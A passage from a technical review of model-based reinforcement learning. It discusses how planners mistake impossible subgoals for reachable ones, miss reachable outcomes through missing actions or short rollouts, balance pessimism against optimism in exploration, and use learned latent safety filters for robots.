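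In one experiment, about 8% of the generated subgoals were impossible. If the subgoals were independent, about 22% of three-subgoal chains would contain at least one impossible subgoal (about 113 of 512 random chains), as would about 39% of six-subgoal chains. The search favours the chains that look shortest, so it will choose a chain with an impossible subgoal if the planner underestimates that chain's length by enough.

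Skipper, an earlier planner by some of the same researchers, is less fragile. It treats the current state and a set of candidate subgoals as points in a graph, estimates the reward and travel time between each pair, and computes the best route. If the agent strays from its route, the other candidates are still available.

Both planners at least estimate how hard a subgoal is to reach. *Identifying and Addressing Delusions for Target-Directed Decision-Making* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same work, contrasts them with Director, an agent that has no such estimate and has to accept every subgoal it generates.

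### Three kinds of target

The researchers used their game SwordShieldMonster because they could work out which of its subgoals are impossible. The game takes place on a grid with randomly placed lava. The agent moves one cell at a time and must collect a sword and a shield before it reaches a monster. The episode ends if the agent steps into lava or reaches the monster without both items. There is always a safe route to the reward.

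Since the agent can't drop either item, the game's states fall into four groups: neither item, sword only, shield only, and both. The agent can move from the first group to either of the middle two, and from there to the last, but never back. A *target*, Zhao and colleagues' word for a state that the planner proposes, belongs to one of three categories, which they label G.0, G.1 and G.2. Each category has a corresponding error that a planner can make when evaluating the target.

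| Target | Example in the game | Error in judging it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable (G.0) | A free cell with a safe route to it | Treating it as unreachable (E.0) | The planner drops a good subgoal and may pick an impossible one |
| Nonexistent (G.1) | A grid with no agent on it, or an agent in a cell surrounded by lava | Treating it as reachable (E.1) | The agent heads for a state that never occurs |
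| Closed off (G.2) | A state without the sword, once the agent has the sword | Treating it as reachable (E.2) | The agent heads for a state it can't return to |

Nonexistent and closed-off targets are both false positives. Rejecting a reachable target is a false negative, and a planner that filters its subgoals can make this error even when the generator works correctly. The remaining subgoals may also be more dangerous than the rejected one.

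A target can be unreachable before the agent has taken any action. For example, an agent that starts an episode with the sword in hand could never reach a state without it. Like the goal room behind the locked door, such a state looks realistic, so a filter that checks only appearances will accept it.

The order of subgoals matters for the same reason. An agent with neither item can reach a state where it holds only the sword or one where it holds only the shield, but it cannot reach one and then the other. Checking each subgoal from the agent's current state would miss this, so a planner has to check whether each subgoal can be reached from the state before it.

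### Counting the steps to a target

Zhao and colleagues leave the generator as it is and add a *feasibility evaluator*, a small neural network that takes a state and a target and estimates how many steps the agent's policy would need to get from one to the other. It learns alongside the agent, from the same recorded transitions. For each transition from state s to state s′, and a chosen target g, the update is

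steps(s, g) ← 1 + steps(s′, g),

with two exceptions. If s′ counts as reaching g, then steps(s′, g) is 0. If the episode has ended at s′ without reaching g, it is infinity.

Suppose the target is the last cell of a corridor. From the cell next to it, one move reaches the target, so the estimate is 1 + 0 = 1. From the cell before that, the estimate is 1 + 1 = 2, and so on back along the corridor. If a move leads into lava, its estimate is immediately infinite.

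Suppose the target doesn't exist, and the evaluator's initial estimate is 4 steps from every state. Each round of updates adds 1 to every estimate, so the estimates rise to 5, then 6, and keep rising because no state ever counts as reaching the target. The evaluator therefore learns that the target is unreachable without anyone labeling it as such.

The update also depends on the action the agent's policy would take at s′ with g as its target, even if the agent was pursuing a different target when it recorded the transition. One recorded step can therefore train the evaluator on many targets.

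The evaluator outputs a histogram, with a probability for each number of steps, because a single number would be a poor summary when the outcome is uncertain. Suppose the agent reaches a target in 4 steps half the time, in 6 steps 30% of the time, and falls into lava otherwise. The agent usually arrives, but the average number of steps is infinite because it never arrives when it falls into lava. Adding up the bars up to a chosen horizon gives the chance of arriving within that horizon. In this example, the chance is 0 within 3 steps, 0.5 within 5 and 0.8 within 10.

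The histogram in the experiments had 16 bars, and the last one covered everything from 16 steps upwards, including targets that are never reached. This is enough to choose nearby subgoals, but it can't separate a distant target from an unreachable one. Opposite corners of an empty 12 by 12 grid are 22 moves apart, so a target in the far corner would look the same as one that doesn't exist. A planner can get around this by adding a subgoal in between.

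The planners use the estimates differently. LEAP searches for short chains, so it is unlikely to choose a subgoal with a very large step count. Skipper discounts a route's rewards by travel time, using a discount factor computed directly from the evaluator's histogram. This factor should be 0 for a target that the agent never reaches, which removes the target from the graph.

### Training on targets the agent never reaches

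Agents that pursue targets often learn from *hindsight relabelling*, which Andrychowicz and colleagues introduced in 2017. This method replaces the intended target in the record with a state that the agent visited, so a failed attempt still provides a useful example. If an agent sets out for the shield but ends up in another cell, the attempt becomes an example of how to reach that cell.

Every target in such data exists. The update would raise the step count of a nonexistent target, but it never runs on one, so more training on the same data doesn't help. The evaluator's estimate for an impossible target is therefore a guess based on similar real targets. The robot that had only gone through unlocked doors had the same problem.

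Whether training includes unreachable targets depends on which visited states the method picks as targets. One common version picks only states from later in the same episode, so the agent always reaches the target. Another picks any state from the episode, including earlier ones, which pairs some states with targets that are no longer reachable. But an agent that takes the sword first is never in a shield-only state during that episode, so the episode cannot pair holding the sword with a shield-only target. Short episodes also cover too little of the grid to teach the evaluator about distant targets.

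Zhao and colleagues mix three sources of targets:

- Half come from the same episode. These are mostly close by, and they matter most for choosing the next subgoal.
- A quarter come from other episodes of the same task. An episode where the agent took the sword first can borrow a shield-only state from one where it took the shield first, and the evaluator can learn that the two don't connect.
- A quarter come straight from the generator at the moment of training, so they include whatever impossible targets it currently produces.

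(In practice the program picks the same episode two times in three and another episode otherwise, then replaces the result with a generated target one time in four.)

The generated targets are also unlabelled. Most are reachable, and the update separates these from the unreachable ones by whether the agent's steps ever lead to them. This avoids the mistake of the crude method in *World Models Dream of Success*, which labelled every altered replay as a failure.

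With a fixed amount of training, each example with a distant or impossible target in the mixture replaces one with a nearby reachable target, for which the planner most needs accurate estimates. Generated targets also take extra computation, because the generator has to run during training.

The generator and the evaluator need different training data. When the researchers trained the generator on states from anywhere in an episode, or from other episodes, it proposed unreachable targets significantly more often than when they used only later states from the same episode. They therefore trained the generator on later states in their main comparisons and reserved the harder examples for the evaluator.

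### What happened when planners rejected bad targets

Zhao and colleagues trained each agent in the main Skipper test for 1.5 million interactions on 50 fixed layouts of the game, each 12 by 12 cells. They repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. They tested the agents on new layouts at four levels of lava density, two below the training level and two above. In training an agent could start almost anywhere, but in these tests it started with neither item, at the edge farthest from the monster.

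About 3% of the generator's targets were nonexistent and about 5% were closed off. With the evaluator, Skipper judged both kinds more accurately, chose them less often as its next subgoal, and did better on the new layouts. The researchers describe the improvements as significant and plot them with 95% confidence intervals, but don't give their sizes in the text.

As expected, a larger share of generated targets in training reduced errors about nonexistent states, and a larger share of targets from other episodes reduced errors about closed-off states. On the new layouts, Skipper did best with half its targets from the same episode and half from other episodes, which makes sense in a game where closed-off states are the main difficulty.

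A second game, RandDistShift, removes that difficulty by giving the agent both items from the start, so the only problem targets left are nonexistent ones. Ordinary Skipper already did well there. The best results came from an equal mix of same-episode and generated targets, which again matched the kind of error the game allows.

LEAP had more trouble, failing so often on the 12 by 12 version of SwordShieldMonster that the results were hard to analyse. The researchers therefore used 8 by 8 grids and at most three subgoals per chain. The larger grid needs more subgoals, and each one adds another chance of an impossible link. The evaluator reduced the share of impossible subgoals in LEAP's plans and improved LEAP's results on new layouts, much more in RandDistShift than in SwordShieldMonster.

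Even a good filter might leave LEAP exposed to impossible subgoals. Suppose an evaluator rejects 90% of impossible targets and wrongly rejects 5% of reachable ones. Out of 1,000 targets, 80 of them impossible, it accepts 8 impossible and 874 reachable ones. Fewer than 1% of the accepted targets are impossible, and the share of bad three-subgoal chains, those with at least one impossible target, falls from 22% to about 3%. But a search that starts from 512 chains would still have about 14 bad ones to choose from, built on the impossible targets that the evaluator mistook for reachable.

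Rejection also may not explain all of LEAP's improvement. In SwordShieldMonster, LEAP did best with the mixture of same-episode and generated targets, even though that mixture does the least to address closed-off states. The researchers think this is because it gave LEAP the most accurate distance estimates for *reachable* subgoals. If so, part of the improvement came from these better estimates. For Skipper, generated targets seemed to make these estimates worse.

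Dyna, a method from 1991, gives cleaner evidence. It uses a model to practise between real actions rather than to choose subgoals. The model predicts a next state, and the agent uses that state's value to update its estimate of the current state's value. If the predicted state is impossible, its value is arbitrary, and the update passes that error on to a real state. Zhao and colleagues cancelled the update whenever the evaluator gave the predicted state less than a 5% chance of being reachable in one step.

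In Dyna, the evaluator only cancels updates, so better distance estimates can't help in any other way. With the evaluator, Dyna's value estimates moved closer to the true ones in both games, and it earned more reward on the training layouts. The researchers did not compare it on new layouts, where they expect this kind of planner to be weaker. Jafferjee and colleagues had shown in 2020 that rejecting impossible states helps Dyna when the evaluator is perfect, and these experiments use a learned one instead.

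The 5% threshold is designed to remove false positives, but it would need more care in an environment with rare events, where it could also remove real dangers. If a robot slips off a ledge one time in 25, even a perfectly accurate evaluator would reject the fall as a next state, because its probability is only 4%. The agent would then stop learning from imagined falls.

### Recognising arrival, and other limits

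A 12 by 12 grid with four combinations of items has at most 576 states, so the researchers could calculate the true number of steps between any two of them and check the evaluator against it. An exact check like this is rarely possible for a robot with a camera.

The update has a more basic requirement, a test of whether the agent has reached its target. In the grid, the agent's state must match the target exactly. A robot in a continuous space never matches a target exactly, so under this test every target would look unreachable. But a looser test can count an impossible target as reached. If the robot only has to come within 10 cm, it can pass the test for a target 5 cm inside a wall by standing next to the wall.

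Zhao and colleagues also cover targets that stand for a set of states. Such a target is as reachable as the reachable states in it, so adding nonexistent states to the set does no harm if reaching any member is enough. In two further experiments, they counted the agent as reaching the target if it came within one cell of it, and the evaluator still learned step counts close to the true ones. But if the plan of the robot at the wall depends on getting to the other side, reaching just any member of the set is not enough.

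They also tried the evaluator on Atari video games with DreamerV2, an agent that learns from rollouts in latent states. DreamerV2 has no arrival test, so they built one. It treats two latent states as the same if they are close, after allowing for how much each part normally varies, and the agent predicts similar rewards and values for them. When the evaluator rejected an imagined state, the agent did not use that state's value in learning.

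After 100,000 interactions, the gains over ordinary DreamerV2 were negligible. The researchers suspect that for much of that time the evaluator was learning distances between latent states that were still changing. They expect longer training to help but lacked the computing power to try it. The result doesn't show whether the method works in larger environments.

This work is included in Zhao's doctoral thesis, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025). Zhao names the experiments as the main limitation and calls for tests on more kinds of planners and in environments with more complex features. Zhao also restricts the methods to new situations where the local rules stay the same. In the test layouts, the lava is in different places, but it still ends the episode, and the agent still can't drop the sword. An evaluator can learn such patterns and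 apply them elsewhere. If a new environment let the agent put the sword down, the evaluator would keep rejecting states without it until new experience corrected the estimate.

A similar delay can occur when the agent changes, because the step counts describe what its current policy can do. A robot that hasn't learned to turn a door handle can't reach the room behind a closed door, so the evaluator should reject that room as a subgoal for now. Once the robot learns to use the handle, the old estimate is too high. Rejecting the room could also slow that learning by giving the robot fewer reasons to approach the door. After a rejection, the agent can generate another subgoal or explore at random, and random exploration might still take it to the handle.

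## Reachable outcomes that the planner never considers

A planner can overlook reachable outcomes for many reasons besides a policy that hasn't yet learned to turn a door handle. These omissions are harder to notice than false positives, because when a robot never considers a route, its records look the same as if the route didn't exist.

### Why planners miss real outcomes

If no robot in the training data ever turned right at the corridor, the data don't determine what the model predicts there, so the model can easily leave out the ledge and the pit. Collecting more data with the same policy doesn't help if that policy always turns left.

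*Beyond Conservatism* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which ordinary data are enough. Suppose the robot usually spends 1% of its time near the ledge, but spends half its time there after someone shoves it. If no situation becomes more than 50 times as common after the shove, the model's average error is at most 50 times its usual average. If the shove puts the robot somewhere it never normally goes under its policy, the usual average places no limit on the average error after the shove.

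A model can also lack an action. Suppose the robot can crouch, and a low passage leads to the goal room, but the designer gave the planner only "forward", "left", "right" and "open". The goal room is reachable because the robot's body can get there. But the passage never appears in the model's imagined set, however accurate the model is about the four actions it includes.

Another cause is a state description that omits something that affects the outcome. Suppose the door opens for a robot carrying a keycard, but the model's state records only the robot's position. If nine out of ten recorded attempts at the door were made without the card, a model that predicts the most likely result will predict that the door stays shut, even for a robot that has the card. If the model kept both results as possible, the planner would consider the open door, but it would also send robots without a card to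 try it. Adding the card to the state description fixes both errors.

A planner can also miss an outcome that its model predicts, since the imagined set includes predictions that the search never tries. Under *pessimism*, for example, the planner subtracts a penalty from any plan whose predicted results are uncertain, so a route to the goal room may score too low for the planner to choose it.

A planner can also miss a reachable outcome by stopping its search too early. With 4 actions and 10 steps, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 possible sequences, so 1,000 random samples have about a 0.1% chance of including a given one. An even chance would take about 727,000 samples. The odds are much better when many sequences lead to the same outcome. If only the first five actions matter, one sequence in 1,024 works, and 1,000 samples have about a 62% chance of including at least one that does.

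Most planners guide their sampling. Spieler and Behnke's planner starts from what a learned policy would do, which finds good plans quickly but makes it even less likely to consider a very different one. That may be acceptable when looking for a way to a goal, but it is a poor way to check for danger. If one sequence in 10,000 leads to the pit, even 1,000 random samples will miss every such sequence about 90% of the time. Searching more reduces this problem, but it also gives the planner more chances to find a plan that the model scores too highly.

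### Actions the agent doesn't know about

The planner can't find the crouch by searching more, because crouching isn't among the actions it searches over. Halpern, Rong and Saxena (2010), in *MDPs with Unawareness*, asked when an agent in this position can learn to behave well. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical description of an environment with states, actions and rewards.) Their agent knows that it may be missing some actions, since otherwise it would have no reason to look for them.

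"MDPs with Unawareness" gives the agent an extra action, *explore*, which leaves the state unchanged but may reveal a new action. Let D(j, t) be the probability that the t-th attempt in a state reveals something, if j actions remain undiscovered there and the earlier attempts all failed. How D changes with t depends on the kind of search. Someone feeling for the power button on a new phone becomes more likely to find it with each spot they rule out. For someone looking for a mathematical proof, the chance of success may fall with each failure. For someone testing possibilities at random, it stays the same.

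Suppose one action is missing and D(1, t) = 1/(t + 1)². The first attempt succeeds with probability 1/4, the second with probability 1/9, and so on. The probability that all of the first t attempts fail is

(1 − 1/4)(1 − 1/9) … (1 − 1/(t + 1)²) = (t + 2) / (2(t + 1)).

The probability that the agent has not found the missing action is 0.75 after one attempt, about 0.55 after ten and about 0.50 after a hundred. Even an agent that explores forever has only a 50% chance of finding it. If the best known action gives a reward of r₁ per step and the missing one gives r₂, no method can achieve an expected average reward above (r₁ + r₂)/2 per step. This limit holds even if the agent knows that exactly one action is missing and what reward it gives.

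If D(1, t) is 1/(t + 1) instead, the probability that the first t attempts all fail is 1/(t + 1), so 99 attempts reduce it to 1%. The two cases differ because the sum D(1, 1) + D(1, 2) + D(1, 3) + … is finite in the first case and infinite in the second.

Halpern and colleagues prove that, in general, this sum determines whether an agent can learn to behave near-optimally, meaning that its average reward comes as close as required to the best possible, with a probability as close to 1 as required. An agent can learn to do this if the sum is infinite. No algorithm can guarantee it if the sum is finite, no single attempt is certain to succeed, and a missing action might be better than the known ones. (With only one state, the condition uses D(j, t), where j is the number of missing actions.) The sum matters because the probability of t failures in a row is at most e raised to minus the sum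 of the first t terms, and this bound shrinks to zero only if the sum grows without limit.

If the sum grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of attempts, the agent can learn in polynomial time. If it grows only as fast as the logarithm of that logarithm, learning takes exponential time.

URMAX extends R-MAX, an earlier algorithm that assumes any action it hasn't tried enough gives the highest possible reward, and so keeps trying it until it has enough data. URMAX treats *explore* the same way in each state until the sum of discovery probabilities there reaches ln(4N/δ), where N is the number of states and δ is the permitted chance of failure, and then stops exploring that state. With 10 states, a δ of 5% and a constant 1% chance of discovery, this takes 669 attempts in each state. Because URMAX isn't given the number of states or actions, it starts with low guesses and reruns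 with higher ones forever, so it can never confirm that none are missing.

The theory is useful mainly for showing what an agent needs to know before it can stop looking, including the discovery probabilities, and it is hard to see where a robot would get reliable values for those. Halpern and colleagues suggest that an agent learning to fly a helicopter could test a finite grid of control settings at random, which gives a constant D and therefore polynomial time. But the constant can be tiny. A humanoid robot with 20 joints and 3 possible commands for each has about 3.5 billion combinations, and if only one is useful, an even chance of finding it takes about 2.4 billion random attempts. The assumption that *explore* leaves the state unchanged also suits a chess player thinking about a move better than a helicopter trying random controls in the air.

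### What lies beyond the last imagined step

An agent can know every action, have a perfect model, and still ignore what happens after its rollouts end. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, found this in methods that learn from a fixed set of records, without acting in the environment. These methods train a model on the records, generate k-step rollouts from recorded states, and train a policy on the results. They keep k small so the model's errors have less time to grow.

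The agent learns a value Q(s, a), its estimate of the total future reward after taking action a in state s. For each imagined transition from s to s′ with reward r, the update is

Q(s, a) ← r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the policy would take in s′. As in Dyna, an error in the value at s′ passes to s, so the update only works if something also corrects the value at s′.

Suppose a robot moves along a corridor one cell at a time, its records cover cells 0 to 10, and each rollout lasts k = 5 steps. A rollout from cell 10 can pass through cells 11 to 14 and continue, so the agent learns what happens when it acts there. It can reach cell 15 only on the last step, so no update starts from cell 15, and the value there remains the neural network's guess. If the guess is 50, the true value is 0 and γ is 0.99, the error raises the value of cell 14 to 49.5 and that of cell 10 to about 47.5.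 The policy then heads for cell 15, and no update there corrects the guess.

Sims and colleagues call such states *edge-of-reach*, meaning that some policy can reach them in k steps from the recorded states but no policy can reach them sooner. Because the agent never imagines what follows cell 15, it overestimates the value of going there. This error can grow, because raising the values of nearby cells will often raise the network's estimate for cell 15, which raises the nearby values again.

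At the time, researchers usually blamed these methods' poor results on errors in the learned model. They reduced the predicted reward wherever the model seemed uncertain, typically judging uncertainty by how much several trained copies of the model disagreed. Sims and colleagues tested that explanation by replacing the learned model with the simulator's true dynamics and changing nothing else. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so the penalties all become zero and the methods become identical.

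They ran the test on nine datasets from D4RL, a standard benchmark, with three datasets for each of three simulated bodies. MOBILE was a leading method at the time, and RAVL is their own. The scores below are averages for each body, and a score of about 100 corresponds to an expert policy.

| Body | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, true dynamics | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, true dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
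| Half-cheetah | 84.8 | 76.4 | 85.2 | 87.7 |
| Hopper | 107.7 | 31.6 | 101.3 | 103.3 |
| Walker2d | 97.6 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.0 |

Sims and colleagues describe this as complete failure. That is accurate for Walker2d and most of Hopper, but scores barely changed on two of the three Half-cheetah datasets. The result is still striking, because removing model errors should have improved the scores if those errors had been the whole problem.

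The agent's false optimism must have come from its learned values rather than from states where the learned model predicted huge rewards. Explaining those values would have required rewards of around 100 million per step, but the rewards the agent sampled stayed below 10.

To confirm the cause, the researchers built a simple environment in which the agent moves a point around a plane. The agent used the true dynamics but practised with 10-step rollouts instead of full 30-step episodes. Its performance improved at first, but then it began to aim for places it had never acted in, and eventually it ignored the reward and headed for an arbitrary edge-of-reach state. When they replaced the learned values with the correct ones only at edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states the agent encountered, it learned successfully.

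RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) is a practical substitute for that correction, since nobody knows the correct values in a real task. It trains several value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates in each update. The estimates tend to be similar for states from which the agent has practised acting and to differ for edge-of-reach states, so taking the lowest is especially cautious at the edge.

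With the true dynamics, RAVL averaged 96.0 over the nine datasets and MOBILE averaged 38.5. With learned models, MOBILE averaged 80.0 and RAVL 77.3 over the full set of 12 datasets, which adds three recorded from random behaviour. So RAVL didn't beat the older methods with the learned models they were designed for, but it kept working when the model improved. Sims and colleagues point out that models for this benchmark are already very accurate, and that a harder environment might need protection from model errors as well.

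Short rollouts limit how much a model's prediction errors accumulate, but they can also make the planner miss outcomes that take more steps to reach. An agent with a perfect model would have no reason to stop after five or ten steps. The experiment shows, however, that improving a model's one-step predictions isn't enough if the agent still stops its rollouts at the same point.

### Longer rollouts

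Later work has tried to lengthen the rollouts. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) builds on the fact that an update over H steps multiplies the value of the final state by γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, that value keeps 95% of its weight after 5 steps, but only 13% after 200 and less than 1% after 500. After a long rollout, an error in the estimated value of the final state therefore has little effect on the update.

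The model's errors can grow over so many steps. Ni and colleagues' algorithm, NEUBAY, trains 100 copies of the model and stops a rollout when the copies' predictions differ more than they do for any recorded transition. It also normalises the network's internal signals, which limits how far a prediction can move in one step. In most of the tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the longer rollouts ran for 64 to 512 steps.

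Ni and colleagues then made the stopping rule stricter. When rollouts stopped at a level of disagreement that a tenth of the recorded transitions exceeded, the average score on the 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the learned values became far too high. This fits Sims and colleagues' explanation well, although NEUBAY is a different algorithm. It is also consistent with advising robots to plan a few steps and then replan, because a robot that acts in the environment keeps collecting evidence that can correct its values, which an agent learning only from old records can't do.

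Another approach is to plan equally far ahead with fewer predictions. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to predict the state after a whole sequence of actions, or *chunk*. With chunks of 10 actions, a 100-step rollout needs only 10 predictions. The agent generates several chunks that resemble the recorded behaviour and picks the one with the highest estimated value. This keeps it away from actions that the model is likely to mispredict, but the agent also won't consider a useful manoeuvre unlike anything in the records, even if the model would have predicted its outcome correctly. It can still combine familiar chunks in an order that doesn't appear in the records.

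### Pessimism against optimism

Staying close to the data and penalising uncertainty are both forms of pessimism. They remove false positives, because many impossible predictions are uncertain, but they also remove real options that the agent has seldom or never tried. Optimism, which favours uncertain options, brings those options back, along with the impossible predictions that pessimism would have removed.

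Ni and colleagues illustrate the drawback of pessimism with a choice between two slot machines. The records cover only the first machine, which pays out half the time. Their models' predictions differed about ten times as much for the untried machine as for the recorded one, so an agent with a large enough penalty for this disagreement always chose the recorded one. Their own agent has no such penalty. It trains across all the models that fit the records and keeps track of what has happened so far, so it learns to test the untried machine briefly and then keep using whichever machine is better.

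Suppose each agent has 100 turns, and testing the second machine for 10 turns is enough to tell which is better. If the second machine pays out 90% of the time, the agent that tests it wins about 90 times instead of 50. If it pays out only 10% of the time, that agent wins about 46 times. The agent risks losing 4 wins to gain 40, so the test is worthwhile here. The calculation would be different if the untried option were the ledge, because a robot that falls into the pit can't go back to the corridor.

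The benchmark results don't favour either attitude everywhere. Adding a strong penalty to NEUBAY made it much worse on 6 of 8 datasets of low-quality behaviour, where the best actions are likely to be missing from the records. But adding a penalty raised its score on one Hopper dataset from 54.2 to 105.8. Without penalties, NEUBAY was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 datasets that recorded fairly good behaviour in a narrow range of situations. (Ni and colleagues also tuned two settings for each dataset by testing in the true environment. This is common practice in the field, but an agent that really had only old records couldn't do it.)

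### COPlanner

An agent that can act in the environment can combine optimism and pessimism. *COPlanner* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) makes the agent pessimistic about uncertain actions when it practises in its model and optimistic about them when it collects real data. If the agent overestimates an action in the real environment, it tries the action, sees what happens and improves the model, whereas in the model it gets another wrong prediction and trains on it.

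At each step, the planner samples several possible actions from the current policy and uses the model to follow each one a few steps ahead. It measures uncertainty by how much several copies of the model disagree, then scores each option as

predicted reward + α × predicted uncertainty.

The planner takes the first action of the highest-scoring option. The coefficient α is negative when the agent generates imagined practice and positive when it acts in the environment.

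Suppose a familiar route has a predicted reward of 5 and an uncertainty of 0.5, while an unfamiliar one has a predicted reward of 4.5 and an uncertainty of 3. With α = −1, the scores are 4.5 and 1.5, so the agent practises the familiar route in imagination. With α = 1, they are 5.5 and 7.5, so it tries the unfamiliar route for real. If that route is good, the predictions from the copies of the model start to converge, the penalty shrinks, and the agent can practise it in imagination too.

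COPlanner adds up the uncertainty over several steps because a harmless first step can lead to states the model can't predict reliably. Earlier methods often generated each imagined transition before checking its uncertainty, then discarded or down-weighted the uncertain ones, while COPlanner is designed to avoid generating them. Its score also includes the predicted reward, which steers real exploration away from states that are new but useless, such as the many ways a walking robot can fall over.

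Wang and colleagues report that adding COPlanner to existing methods roughly halved the real experience they needed to learn. Average performance rose by 16.9% on one set of control tasks, 32.8% on another, and 9.6% on tasks where the agent sees only images. But COPlanner can recover only some kinds of missing outcome. All of its candidate actions come from the current policy, so it won't try an action that the policy almost never produces, or discover one missing from the agent's action vocabulary. It also doesn't help with an unseen ledge if every copy of the model wrongly predicts that turning right is harmless.

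### Exploring without going over the ledge

Newer methods add optimism in different places. *SOMBRL* (2025) adds a bonus for *epistemic uncertainty* (uncertainty due to lack of data) to the reward that the agent plans for. The agent only pursues reward if there is no bonus, and ignores reward to explore if the bonus is extremely large. *Optimistic World Models* (2026) changes the model instead, adding a term to its training that pushes imagined transitions towards high-reward outcomes. This deliberately creates some false positives so that the agent will test them. The model also has to fit the real data, which should correct a false positive once the agent has tested it, but the error would remain if the agent couldn't run the test.

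Neither kind of bonus distinguishes an uncertain corridor from an uncertain cliff. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by giving the agent a cautious fallback policy. Its algorithm, SOOPER, keeps a running total of the harm done so far. Before each action, it adds a pessimistic estimate of the further harm if the agent took that action and then followed the cautious policy. If the total would reach a fixed limit, the cautious policy takes over.

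Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has used 4. It can take an action whose further cost is pessimistically estimated at 5, since the total is 9, but an action with an estimate of 7 triggers the fallback. (The real calculation also discounts later costs.) As the agent learns more about the environment, the pessimistic estimates fall and it can try actions it previously had to avoid. An imagined rollout ends wherever the fallback would take over, and the agent receives a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from there. This gives the agent a reason to look for safe behaviour that earns more.

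Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent stays within its budget in every episode while it learns. The proof assumes that the cautious policy is safe to begin with, that the true dynamics stay within the model's stated uncertainty, and that the researchers know limits on how sharply the dynamics and costs can change. The budget applies to the expected total cost, so bad outcomes can still happen when the agent stays within it. They tested the method in simulation and on physical hardware.

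Chen and colleagues' agent, RECON, uses two policies to learn to imitate expert demonstrations. The main policy avoids uncertain predictions, while a separate explorer looks for uncertain states from which the main policy could still return to expert-like behaviour. For a robot in a corridor, a nearby unfamiliar state that it might enter by accident is worth exploring, but an equally unfamiliar part of the building far away isn't. In a 500-step episode, the explorer acts for 15 periods of 10 steps each, and the main policy acts for the other 350 steps. Both policies contribute data to the same model, but only the main policy is used after training.

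Chen and colleagues report better imitation with the same amount of real experience on locomotion, navigation and manipulation tasks. RECON's weak point is its test for whether a state is recoverable, which runs the main policy forward for five steps in the learned model and checks whether the last few steps look like expert behaviour. This test is least reliable in states where the model is uncertain, and the explorer targets those states. If the model wrongly predicts that the robot can step off the ledge and walk back to the corridor, RECON will treat the ledge as a good place to explore.

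## Detecting wrong predictions while planning and acting

RECON runs a policy forward in the learned model to judge whether a robot could recover from a state. A robot can apply a similar test to each action before taking it, and choose another if the model predicts that the action would make failure unavoidable. But errors in the model can make this test wrong, so the robot also needs a way to notice wrong predictions while it operates.

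### Checking that failure is still avoidable

*Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy, 2025) presents a *latent safety filter*, which checks each action that another controller proposes and overrides any that would make a failure unavoidable. In one test, a robot arm handles an open bag of sweets and must not spill them. A spill is easy to see in a camera image, but nobody has a practical formula for how the bag, the sweets and the gripper move together, so the filter relies on a learned world model. The filter also has to act before a spill is visible, because once the arm has yanked the closed end of the bag upwards, the sweets will fall out whatever the arm does next.

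The filter uses two learned functions of the latent state z. The *failure classifier*, l(z), is negative if a failure has already happened and positive otherwise. For the bag, the researchers labelled recorded images as safe or failed and trained the classifier on them. The *safety value*, V(z), also takes account of what can happen next:

V(z) = min{l(z), max over actions of V(z′)},

where z′ is the state that the model predicts after the action. V(z) is the lowest value of l that the robot will meet if it acts as safely as it can from now on, so a negative V means that it will fail whatever it does. Ordinary rewards add up over time, which would let a later success make up for a spill. Taking the minimum prevents this.

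In the building with the pit, suppose that l is −1 in the pit and 1 everywhere else, and that the robot can wait at the door. V is then −1 in the pit and 1 at the door. On the ledge, l is 1 because the robot hasn't fallen yet, but the ledge leads only to the pit, so V is min{1, −1} = −1. In the corridor, V is 1 because the better of the two turns has a V of 1.

Before each action, the filter predicts the next state and computes V for that state. If V is above a threshold, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the filter replaces it with the action that has the highest V. In the corridor, the filter allows a left turn and replaces a right turn with a left one. If V were exact, the threshold could be 0, but Nakamura and colleagues used 0.4 in a simulated manipulation task and 0.3 on the physical arm to leave a margin for numerical errors and delays.

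A latent state can contain hundreds of numbers, so computing V exactly is impractical. The researchers trained a neural network to approximate V from imagined rollouts. In their simulated driving test, each rollout started from a recorded observation and lasted only 25 steps so that it would not drift too far from the data.

In the manipulation task, an arm has to lift a green block from between two red ones without toppling them. In one recorded failure, the classifier reacted only at step 28, when the red blocks had fallen, but V was already negative at step 14, when they began to tip. Over 50 trials, the filter reduced the share of trials with a toppled block from 36% to 20% and raised the success rate from 64% to 80%.

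V describes what can happen in the model, which may differ from what can happen in reality. When Nakamura and colleagues trained the driving model on data without right turns, the filter classified states as unsafe if only a right turn would have avoided a collision. The filter is too cautious when the model lacks a real escape, and it overlooks a danger when the model includes an escape that doesn't exist. In the earlier search for the pit, only a false negative could hide a danger. Here a false positive can hide one too, because a positive V indicates that the robot can stay safe.

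### An escape that exists only in the model

*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives an example of an imaginary escape. A simulated car that can steer left, steer right or go straight has to stay out of a grey circle and a purple rectangle. The model learned from images of the car driving, but the car never entered the rectangle in the training data. When the model imagined the car driving into the rectangle, the car jumped to a different, safe place in the next predicted image.

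Suppose the car is at the edge of the rectangle and too close to turn away. All three actions lead to failure, so V should be −1. The model correctly predicts failure for steering left or right, but it predicts that going straight will teleport the car to a place where V is 1. V at the edge is the maximum over the three actions, so it becomes 1. Further updates pass this value back to earlier states, so the filter doesn't intervene as the car approaches. If it did intervene for another reason, it would choose the action with the highest V, which is to drive straight into the rectangle. The same mechanism led Lutter and colleagues' planner to try passing the ball through the bottom of the cup.

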